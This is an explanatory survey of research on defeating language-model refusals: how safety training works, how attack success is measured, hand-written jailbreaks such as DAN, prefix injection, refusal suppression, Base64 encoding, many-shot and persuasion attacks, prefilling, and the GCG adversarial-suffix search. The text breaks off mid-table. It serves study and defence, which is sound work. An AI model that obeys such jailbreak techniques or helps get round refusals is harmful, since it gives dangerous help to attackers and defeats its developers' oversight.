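# How fine-tuning and adversarial prompts defeat the refusals of aligned language models

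## How models are trained to refuse and how failures are counted

A large language model is a neural network that generates text, and a chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer users. Developers also train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 2 Chat to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety training. A user who asks for help building a bomb, for example, normally gets a refusal in the form of a short apology. Since early 2023, researchers have documented two broad ways to defeat these refusals. A jailbreak prompt is an input, either written or found by computer search, that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, without changing the model's parameters. A fine-tuning attack changes the parameters by training the model on a little new data until it stops refusing.

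### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Pretraining sets the model's parameters, or weights, by running the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusting the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable.

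Pretraining does not reward a model for answering questions or for declining them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives an example. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, the pretrained model GPT-3 produced several more story assignments about other characters. A web page could plausibly continue that way, but the output does not fulfil the request.

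Supervised fine-tuning narrows the gap. People write examples of prompts with the replies they want, and the developer trains the model further on these pairs. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights before fine-tuning and Δθ for the change in them. Each of the m examples consists of a system prompt s (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), a user's message u and a target reply a. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a target reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, and the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that product,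 is about 4.6. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.3.

In one gradient step, the training program takes a small batch of examples and calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which makes the target replies a little more probable after their prompts. The same weights produce the answers to every other prompt, so those answers shift too. This is how a few thousand examples can change behaviour on requests that aren't among them.

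The formula contains no term for harm, so a training step makes the target response more likely whether it is a polite refusal or a compliant answer to the same request. Safety training and fine-tuning attacks can therefore use the same operation on different data.

Writing good replies is slow, and people find comparing two replies easier, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. A team of about 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives a prompt x and reply y a single score r(x, y). For each pair of replies, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the reply the contractor preferred, y_l is the other reply, and σ is a function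 that turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred reply scores well above the other.

In the last stage the model wrote replies to another 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusted its weights towards replies with a high value of

$$r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

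The two π's are the probabilities that the model in training and its supervised starting point assign to the same reply, and β sets how much the difference matters. This second term, the KL penalty, keeps the model near its starting point. Without it, the model could drift towards odd replies that score well only because the reward model misjudges them. This training improved usefulness so much that the contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

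InstructGPT, however, did not reliably refuse harmful requests. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, and the resulting models usually followed instructions even when harm could result. When told to be as biased as possible, the models wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the same techniques could train a model to refuse, and OpenAI planned to try this later.

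Anthropic did so a month later. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In about 44,000 comparisons, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In another 42,000, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of the two, which training then treated as the worse. The two aims conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because the most helpful answer to a harmful request is also the most harmful. Training on both sets produced a model that helped with ordinary tasks and politely declined harmful ones.

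Models learn to refuse easily because a stock phrase such as "I can't answer that" scores well on a harmful prompt, so they only have to learn to recognise such prompts. Earlier versions were overcautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also acknowledged that models learned from their data what to avoid, but hardly ever what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request would look like.

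### What developers expected in 2022

Both papers described the drawbacks of this kind of training as small. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Bai and colleagues found that their larger models lost essentially no ability, and concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without this training.

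Both papers were cautious about how well the training would hold up. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that alignment techniques "are not a panacea" and should be one tool among several. The Anthropic paper dealt with average behaviour and left worst-case behaviour, which attackers look for, to future work. It also reported that some answers written by people to sound good while being subtly wrong had fooled its reward models.

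Bai and colleagues expected that safety training could "be mixed with or precede training for other objectives", but said they had not demonstrated this. They had tested RLHF on models already fine-tuned on code, and had trained a reward model on summarisation and safety data together. None of their experiments put safety training first and other training after it, the order that customers of fine-tuning services would soon use.

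### Three levels of access

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. Most users can only send prompts to a hosted model, which is enough to try jailbreak prompts. A person can write these prompts, or another language model can rewrite them until one works. An attacker can also search on a different model for an adversarial suffix (a string added to the request to prevent refusal), which may also work on the hosted model. The provider keeps the weights and can filter requests and replies, limit the number of requests, and close accounts.

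A customer of a fine-tuning service can also upload training data. The provider trains the model on its own machines and gives the customer access to the altered model, but not to its weights. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only training setting they could control was the number of passes over the data. But training makes the target replies more probable, so a customer who chooses those replies can carry out a fine-tuning attack through the data alone. As extra defences, the provider can screen the uploads and test the finished model.

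Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on any data with any objective, use its gradients to search for adversarial suffixes, fix the opening words of its reply, or alter its internal activations while it runs, and no provider can stop them. Fine-tuning is often done with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that open release makes harmful uses hard to limit, whereas a hosted service lets the provider monitor use and withdraw access. They noted that hosting also reduces transparency and gives the provider more power.

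### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a harmful behaviour y as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where the x's are N attack prompts, f(x) is the model's reply, and c is a judge that returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. The definition leaves two things open, namely which requests to use and who or what plays the judge, and the result can swing widely with either.

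AdvBench was an early and popular set of requests. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built it from 500 harmful strings, which an attack must make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, for which any "reasonable attempt" counts as success. They wrote a small number of examples and had a language model without safety training generate the rest. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found repetition and mistakes in the resulting set. Of the 520 instructions they examined, 24 asked for bomb-making directions, and another misused "eco-terrorism" to mean terrorising the environment. A HarmBench author searched Google for 20 AdvBench behaviours and easily found half of them, so a model that answers those requests adds little to what a search engine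 already provides.

The judge that needs the least computation is refusal-phrase matching, in which a program looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts any reply without one as a success. It wrongly counts a reply that apologizes and then complies as a refusal, and a nonsensical reply with no refusal phrase as a success. In an invented example, 60 of 100 replies contain no refusal phrase, but 25 of those 60 are useless because they are incoherent, off topic or empty. Phrase matching gives a success rate of 60%, while a judge that requires a useful answer gives 35% for the same replies.

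Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the limit on how many tokens a model could generate could shift success rates under phrase matching by up to 30%, and that earlier papers had used different limits. They set the limit at 512 and trained a classifier, based on Llama 2 13B, to judge the replies. Their benchmark has 510 behaviours, 110 of which involve images. They ran 18 attacks against 33 models and found that every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though no attack worked on all of them.

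HarmBench counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tried to do what was asked, even if the result is wrong; a malicious program with a bug in it still counts. The aim is to measure the model's safeguards apart from its skill. StrongREJECT, which appeared in the same month, instead measures what the attacker gains. Its 313 requests have checkable answers, and its judge, a language model with a written rubric, scores each reply as

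$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

with both qualities on a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does complete gibberish. In the invented example, if 10 of the 25 useless replies were honest but botched attempts, HarmBench's criterion would give 45%. I would not call either criterion mistaken: a company checking its safety training has reason to care about attempts, and someone estimating harm has reason to care about usable answers.

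Researchers check automatic judges against human ratings, which are expensive to collect. Souly and colleagues spent their whole $2,500 labelling budget on having five people rate 1,361 replies, and took the median rating as the truth. The replies came from 17 jailbreak methods and four models, including one whose makers had trained it not to refuse. The automatic judges performed as follows against these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

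| Judge | Average error (positive = overcounts) | Agreement with humans on the ranking of jailbreaks (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 judge of Qi and colleagues | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT with rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |

Phrase matching's scores were too high by almost half the scale. Worse, it tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, so a researcher who used it to choose the strongest attack would often have chosen a weak one. These errors can't serve as a fixed correction for other papers, because few of the jailbreaks worked on the three models with safety training, and a sample full of useless replies gives a lenient judge many chances to score too high. The GPT-4 judge's figure also doesn't apply directly to the fine-tuning results for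 which Qi and colleagues designed the judge, because they had it grade replies from 1 to 5 and their "harmfulness rate" counts only the replies that received a 5.

Souly and colleagues suspected that many unrefused replies are useless because jailbreaks make a model's answers worse as well as preventing refusals, and they tested this in two ways. They tried 37 jailbreaks on a model that does not refuse, so that only the quality of the answers could vary, and they gave GPT-4o harmless multiple-choice questions wrapped in the same jailbreaks. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce the worst answers. They also read the full replies GPT-4 gave to requests translated into Scots Gaelic, an attack earlier reported to succeed 43% of the time, and found them mostly vacuous or incoherent.

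Lenient judges had exaggerated how well most jailbreaks worked, but the strongest ones still worked when judged strictly, so the models were not safe. A few jailbreaks kept the quality of the answers high, and an attacker who picked the best of the 37 for each request would have scored 0.95 on GPT-4o, 0.99 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.96 on Llama 3.1 70B.

The StrongREJECT team was evaluating its own judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) provides an outside comparison of six judges. On 400 human-labelled replies, JADES, a newer judge that splits a request into sub-questions and scores each, agreed with the raters 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench. The labelled set came from the JADES team, but JADES also led on a second set assembled by a rival judge's team. Results on that second set, which contained no refusals, showed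 the weakness of asking a language model for a simple yes-or-no verdict, as the JailbreakBench judge does. More than a third of the successes it reported were failures according to the human labels.

Even with a good judge, harmfulness scores can vary considerably after fine-tuning because the models themselves vary. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated one training run, changing only the random seed, and got scores as far apart as 0.73 and 0.82.

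## Hand-written jailbreak prompts and their first explanations (early 2023)

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the end of that day users had found several prompts in ordinary language that got around its refusals. The best-known prompt, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), told ChatGPT to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) describes how a 22-year-old student used it to get opinions on Hitler that ChatGPT would normally decline to give. Vice called role play the key to getting past the filters, and users posted new versions of DAN as OpenAI blocked old ones. According to Fortune (2023), Alex Albert set up Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could submit prompts and vote on how well they worked.

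### What the shared prompts achieved

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic collection of jailbreak prompts in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreak prompts, posted by 803 accounts. Most of the posters were probably amateurs, since 79% of the accounts shared only one jailbreak prompt, but 28 accounts refined theirs for more than 100 days.

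Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreak prompts by similarity of wording and found 11 large groups. The earliest, the DAN group, appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Later prompts often combined role play with other devices, such as claims of special privileges, fictional worlds, or orders to disregard earlier instructions. The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. Many are hard to filter by meaning because they resemble harmless prompts for role-playing games.

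The team tested five prompts from each large group by combining them with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the questions on average, and 99.8% with the most effective prompt. Five prompts each got both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer more than 95% of the questions.

GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, because they included topics it often didn't refuse, such as political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice. The average prompt therefore added about 27 percentage points. On some topics the prompts backfired. For example, a character from one prompt declined to write campaign emails, saying this was not part of its job.

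OpenAI's November 2023 update cut the success rate of about 71% of the prompts to below 10%. But when Shen and colleagues reworded 10% of the text in the most effective prompts, the success rate of those prompts on the updated model rose from 48% to 86%. The update had apparently led the model, or a filter around it, to recognise known wordings more than the purpose behind them.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

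In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered two explanations for why prompts like these worked on models that had learned to refuse, and used each to design new attacks.

They called the first "competing objectives". A chat model has learned to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make the first two conflict with the third. In prefix injection, for example, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a harmless-looking phrase of agreement. The model writes the phrase because it has learned to follow harmless instructions. It then has to continue from there, and in its pretraining text, a refusal rarely follows enthusiastic agreement. Refusal suppression relies more directly on instruction following, using rules that forbid the usual wordings of a refusal. This makes the model more likely to start answering, and once it starts,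 it tends to continue.

The second explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training, so a model can understand requests in forms in which it has never learned to refuse them. Wei and colleagues' clearest example was Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 learned Base64 well enough in pretraining to follow encoded instructions, but its safety training probably contained few or no encoded requests. Rare languages, ciphers and unusual output formats can bypass refusals for the same reason.

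To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 prompting methods, including controls, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, which had informed the models' safety training. They labelled the replies by hand, and the table gives the share of requests that drew an on-topic answer.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
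| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Same, with a neutral greeting as the prefix | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Same, with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Popular role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat | 75% | 0% |
| Most effective combination for each model | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks succeeds | 100% | 100% |

The two control versions are the best evidence for competing objectives, because they keep the form of the attack and change only the part that should matter. But the samples are small. On GPT-4, the difference between 22% and 6% is seven requests versus two, and on Claude the prefix made no difference. The evidence for the combined attacks is stronger. Wei and colleagues tested the three strongest attacks on another 317 requests, which they hadn't looked at while designing the attacks and which both models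 refused when asked directly. At least one of the three attacks succeeded on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, regardless of quality, so the share of useful answers may have been lower than the success rate, as it was in Souly and colleagues' tests.

Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. Claude also refused a harmless request inside the same role-play prompts, so the training seems to have taught it to avoid this type of prompt regardless of the request, which left it vulnerable to other types.

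### Why more scale alone does not help

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not remove either problem. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards. The RLHF objective used for InstructGPT, for instance, includes the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, and a term that preserves its ability to predict pretraining text. Training trades refusal off against these aims, and training a bigger model on the same objective involves the same trade-off. They suggested that a full solution might have to bring human values into pretraining.

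Scale can make mismatched generalisation worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode Base64 requests, and 91% of its replies were neither a refusal nor an answer. GPT-4 could decode them and answered a third. Each new skill of this kind adds another form of input that safety training has to cover.

Some prompts, however, worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The popular role-play prompt's success rate fell from 97% of requests to 75%, and another prompt's fell from 97% to 50%. GPT-4 had also received more safety training than its predecessor, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. It supports the modest claim that scale is not enough, but doesn't show how much broader safety training could help.

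Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect, a requirement they called safety-capability parity. For example, a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request encoded in it.

They could confirm their explanations only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not release the models' weights. Later papers still use the explanations, however. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026) builds combined attacks on mismatched generalisation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats both explanations as a prominent hypothesis, but describes the specific reasons for failure as not sufficiently understood.

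### A theorem about long prompts

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, April 2023) had given a more general argument, a proof that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can draw out a behaviour that training has made rare but not removed.

They start by writing the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of two parts:

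$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Here ℙ₋ is a badly behaved component, ℙ₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the bad component before any prompt. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on the behaviour in question. The theorem needs three conditions:

- The weight α is greater than zero.
- The bad component stays bad after every prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.
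- The two components stay distinguishable. On text drawn from the bad component, each further sentence is on average more probable under ℙ₋ than under ℙ₊, by more than a fixed amount β in log probability. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.)

A prompt s then changes the balance between the components in the way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses:

$$\frac{\text{weight of } \mathbb{P}_-}{\text{weight of } \mathbb{P}_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

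A sentence typical of the bad component multiplies these odds by at least about e^β. Enough such sentences outweigh any small α, and the model then continues almost as the bad component would. For any margin ε, Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

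If α is about one in 485 million, log(1/α) is 20. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about five sentences. If further training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the required prompt would grow by only 1.4 sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extended the result to three common situations. If the model has a protective system prompt, the attacker's text must grow in proportion to that prompt's length. In a conversation, the attacker needs more text to offset the model's own well-behaved replies. If the developer samples n replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker's text must grow with the logarithm of n.

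### How far the assumptions fit

The theorem's popular summary, that any behaviour with some probability can be drawn out by a prompt, leaves out the second and third conditions. If a model produces a harmful sentence 1% of the time and a refusal otherwise, whatever the prompt, then no prompt can make the harmful sentence more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because it has no persistently bad component, so the probability of n harmful sentences in a row is 0.01ⁿ, which eventually falls below any fixed α.

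Unlike this imaginary model, real language models adapt to what is in their prompt, but whether they contain the components the theory requires has to be tested. Nobody can extract such components, so Wolf and colleagues made a substitute by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 13B chat with LoRA to show an undesired behaviour. When they fed sentences from this copy to the original chat model, it began to show the same behaviour within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. A protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

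The experiment supports the mechanism for the behaviours tested, which were expressions of attitude such as disagreeableness and opposition to immigration. It does not show that the mechanism also produces detailed answers to dangerous requests, which require the model to know the answer. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and a model can write one bad sentence and then stop.

Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for its pretrained version. They conjectured from this that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, and so easier to elicit with a prompt.

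The theorem covers only a model with fixed weights that receives the prompt and returns its reply, so it does not show that a system with outside filters must fail. The prompts in the proof consist of several sentences of the unwanted behaviour, so an input filter might well recognise them, and an output filter could block the reply even if the attack on the model succeeded. In practice, the filters of 2023 added little protection. Shen and colleagues tested three moderation tools against the jailbreaks they had collected, and the best lowered the success rate by only 9 percentage points. Developers later built stronger classifier safeguards.

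### Searches that failed on text and succeeded on images

The theorem guarantees that a prompt exists but doesn't provide a practical way to find one for a model's actual bad component. In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested whether a computer search could find one in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They ran two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, against open models. Each method could choose up to 30 tokens of the input to try to make the model write a particular toxic phrase. On Vicuna, a chat model with some safety training, the better method succeeded at most 8% of the time.

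To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the searches were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test problems with known solutions. They fed very large numbers of token sequences to GPT-2, a small older model, and recorded cases in which a rare sequence produced an unusual next token. They then tested whether the search methods could find any input with the same effect. ARCA solved 11% of these problems and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved only 31% and 10%. Their failures on Vicuna were therefore little evidence that the model was safe.

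Images were far easier to attack than text because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, and the gradient gives the direction of change that makes a harmful reply more likely. Text consists of separate tokens, so a search can't adjust a word slightly in the same way. Carlini and colleagues adjusted images until the model was likely to begin its reply with a chosen harmful phrase. The attack succeeded every time on all four open image-and-text systems they tested.

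They tested small systems and used a narrow definition of harm, counting a reply as harmful if it contained a listed toxic word. But the image results showed that some inputs could make the language model inside these systems act against its training, even though nobody had found a text that did so. They conjectured that a better search would find such texts, and GCG, a search method published the following month, found them in the form of adversarial suffixes.

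### Ordinary language since 2024

People writing prompts by hand also gained more room during 2023, as the longest context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens to millions. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled these windows with hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, followed by a new request. The model tends to continue the pattern through what is called in-context learning. The attack worked on widely used models from several companies.

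Its effectiveness followed a power law, in which the negative log probability of the harmful reply falls roughly as

$$-\log p \approx C\,n^{-a}$$

where n is the number of examples, and C and a are constants measured for the model and task. With invented values of C = 16 and a = 0.5, four examples give the reply a probability of 0.03%, 64 examples 14%, and 256 examples 37%. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of curve for Llama 3.1 8B.

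Many-shot prompting resembles the process in Wolf and colleagues' proof, since both accumulate examples of bad behaviour until the model continues them. The measured improvement is slower than their main theorem would suggest, because it follows a power law that flattens out, while the theorem's odds grow exponentially. Wolf and colleagues had allowed for this in a version of their argument where each further sentence separates the two components less. The limit on prompt length, which they had mentioned as a possible protection, became much weaker as context windows grew.

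Much shorter prompts can also work. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, researchers at the Wharton School and elsewhere, applied established techniques for persuading people to GPT-4o mini, and its compliance with objectionable requests rose from 33% to 72%. Their larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), tested three reasoning models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash), which work through a problem before replying. Over 126,000 conversations, the models' compliance with requests for help making regulated drugs rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

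All seven persuasion techniques raised compliance. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length, tone and context, so extra wording alone is unlikely to explain the increases. Commitment, in which the user first obtains help with a milder request, raised compliance from 47% to 83%, while praise raised it from 19% to 26%. Meincke and colleagues caution against using these results to rank the techniques, because the effect depended heavily on how they phrased each one.

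The starting rate of 35% also reflects how Meincke and colleagues chose the drugs. They picked ones for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the 16-point rise applies to borderline requests and may not carry over to requests that models always refuse. They suggest that models learn from human text how people respond to authority or shared identity, and that human feedback then rewards cooperative replies. If so, persuasion would be a case of competing objectives.

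In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, through DeepSeek's own hosted service. The model refused every direct request concerning weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Under three attacks, it complied with 98 to 100% of the requests in every domain.

One attack used a public jailbreak prompt claiming that the model was in a developer test mode, and another claimed special authority. The third used prefilling, in which the attacker fixes the first words of the reply. Prefilling exploits much the same weakness as prefix injection, but the attacker writes the opening instead of asking the model to write it. The three attacks took an estimated 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

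DeepSeek's R1 model had already failed a similar test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, blocking none of 50 common jailbreak prompts (Fortune, 2025). These results cover only one developer's safeguards. Training can stop a familiar type of prompt, as it did with Claude v1.3 in 2023. But the public prompt in the 2026 test still worked on V4-Pro, unchanged, after someone had posted it on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek can still add filters to its own service, but it can't patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

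## Adversarial suffixes found by computer search (July 2023)

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* described Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a more effective search than the text searches that had mostly failed for Carlini and colleagues a month earlier. Two members of that team also worked on the new paper. GCG leaves a harmful request unchanged and uses an open-weight model to find an adversarial suffix to add after it.

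### The target of the search

Zou and colleagues did not look for suffixes that produce one particular harmful answer. Many different answers would serve an attacker, and a suffix tuned to one of them would be of little use with other requests. Their target was an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request, along the lines of "Sure, here is how to...". As with prefix injection, the attack relies on the model's tendency to carry on as it has begun. For a request x and a suffix s, the loss is

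$$\mathcal{L}(x,s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log p\big(y_t \mid x,\, s,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

where the y's are the H tokens of the target opening. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same quantity by changing the weights. GCG keeps the weights fixed and changes the input.

The target opening has to restate the request. If the target were only "Sure", the search could lower the loss with a suffix that changes the subject, for instance by asking for a joke. The model would then begin its reply with "Sure" but answer the request for a joke instead of the original one.

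### Choosing which token to swap

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix and improves it one token at a time. Trying every possible swap would take far too long, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a ten-token suffix allows about 320,000 single swaps, and computing the exact loss for each one requires a separate run of the model.

The gradient gives a quick estimate for all of them at once. A model receives each token as a list of numbers with a 1 in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. The calculation treats these numbers as if they could vary smoothly, and finds a slope g for every token v at every position i. The estimated loss after a swap is

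$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} + g_{i,v} - g_{i,\text{current}}$$

This estimate is rough because a slope describes the effect of a very small change, whereas a swap replaces a whole token. GCG therefore uses it only to shortlist promising tokens for each position. It then randomly samples swaps from all the shortlists, runs the model on each one to get the exact loss, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. The next step starts from the new suffix.

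In an invented example, the suffix has two positions and the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D. The current suffix is A A and its loss is 3.0, so the model gives the target opening a probability of e^−3.0, or about 5%. The shortlist contains two swaps for each position.

| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact loss | Probability of the target opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1: A to B | 1.6 | 3.3 | 4% |
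| Position 1: A to C | 2.2 | 2.7 | 7% |
| Position 2: A to D | 2.0 | 2.4 | 9% |
| Position 2: A to B | 2.3 | 1.9 | 15% |

Of the four swaps on the shortlist, the one with the worst estimate works best, and the one with the best estimate makes the suffix worse. If the random sample includes the swap that works best, GCG moves to the suffix A B.

Unlike AutoPrompt, the older method HotFlip follows the gradient without checking whether a swap helps, so it would have made the first swap in the table. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) developed AutoPrompt to find out what language models had learned in pretraining. They turned tasks into fill-in-the-blank sentences and searched for extra words that helped the model fill the blank correctly. With a few such words, most of them meaningless to a human reader, RoBERTa classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91% accuracy and no fine-tuning.

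Like GCG, AutoPrompt shortlists tokens by gradient and then tests them exactly, but at each step it tries replacements at only one position, chosen in advance. If that were position 1 in the example, AutoPrompt would replace A with C and reach a probability of 7%. GCG samples replacements from every position and uses the same number of model runs.

### One suffix for many requests

To make a universal attack, Zou and colleagues added up the losses over many requests x and, if they wanted the suffix to transfer, over several models m:

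$$\min_{s}\;\sum_{m}\sum_{j}\mathcal{L}_m(x_j,s)$$

Summing the losses over several requests can change which swap is best. Suppose a second request has a loss of 2.5 with the suffix A A, 4.0 with A B and 2.1 with C A. Over both requests, A B has a total loss of 5.9, worse than the 5.5 of the starting suffix, while C A brings the total down to 4.8. The search did better when it began with one request and added each new one only after the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

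Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt on two open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, allowing each method the same number of model runs. They also tried two other search methods, GBDA and PEZ, which almost never succeeded.

| Test | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reproduces an exact harmful string | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
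| A separate suffix for each request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix, on the 25 requests used in the search | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| The same suffix, on 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

The last row matters most for safety because it shows that an attacker could run the search once, on 25 requests, and find a suffix that got Llama 2 to answer 84% of requests not used in the search. On Vicuna the simpler AutoPrompt did just as well, so GCG's advantage appeared mainly on the model with more safety training. Surprisingly, the shared suffix beat the separate ones on Llama 2, perhaps because a search over many requests is less likely to get stuck on the peculiarities of one.

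Some suffixes contained readable fragments that read as rough requests for the target opening, even though each search had started from an arbitrary string. Others had no obvious meaning.

### Transfer to hosted models

Zou and colleagues then created suffixes using Vicuna models of two sizes, in one case adding two Guanaco models, and tested them on hosted models whose weights they did not have. The table gives success rates over 388 harmful requests.

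| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
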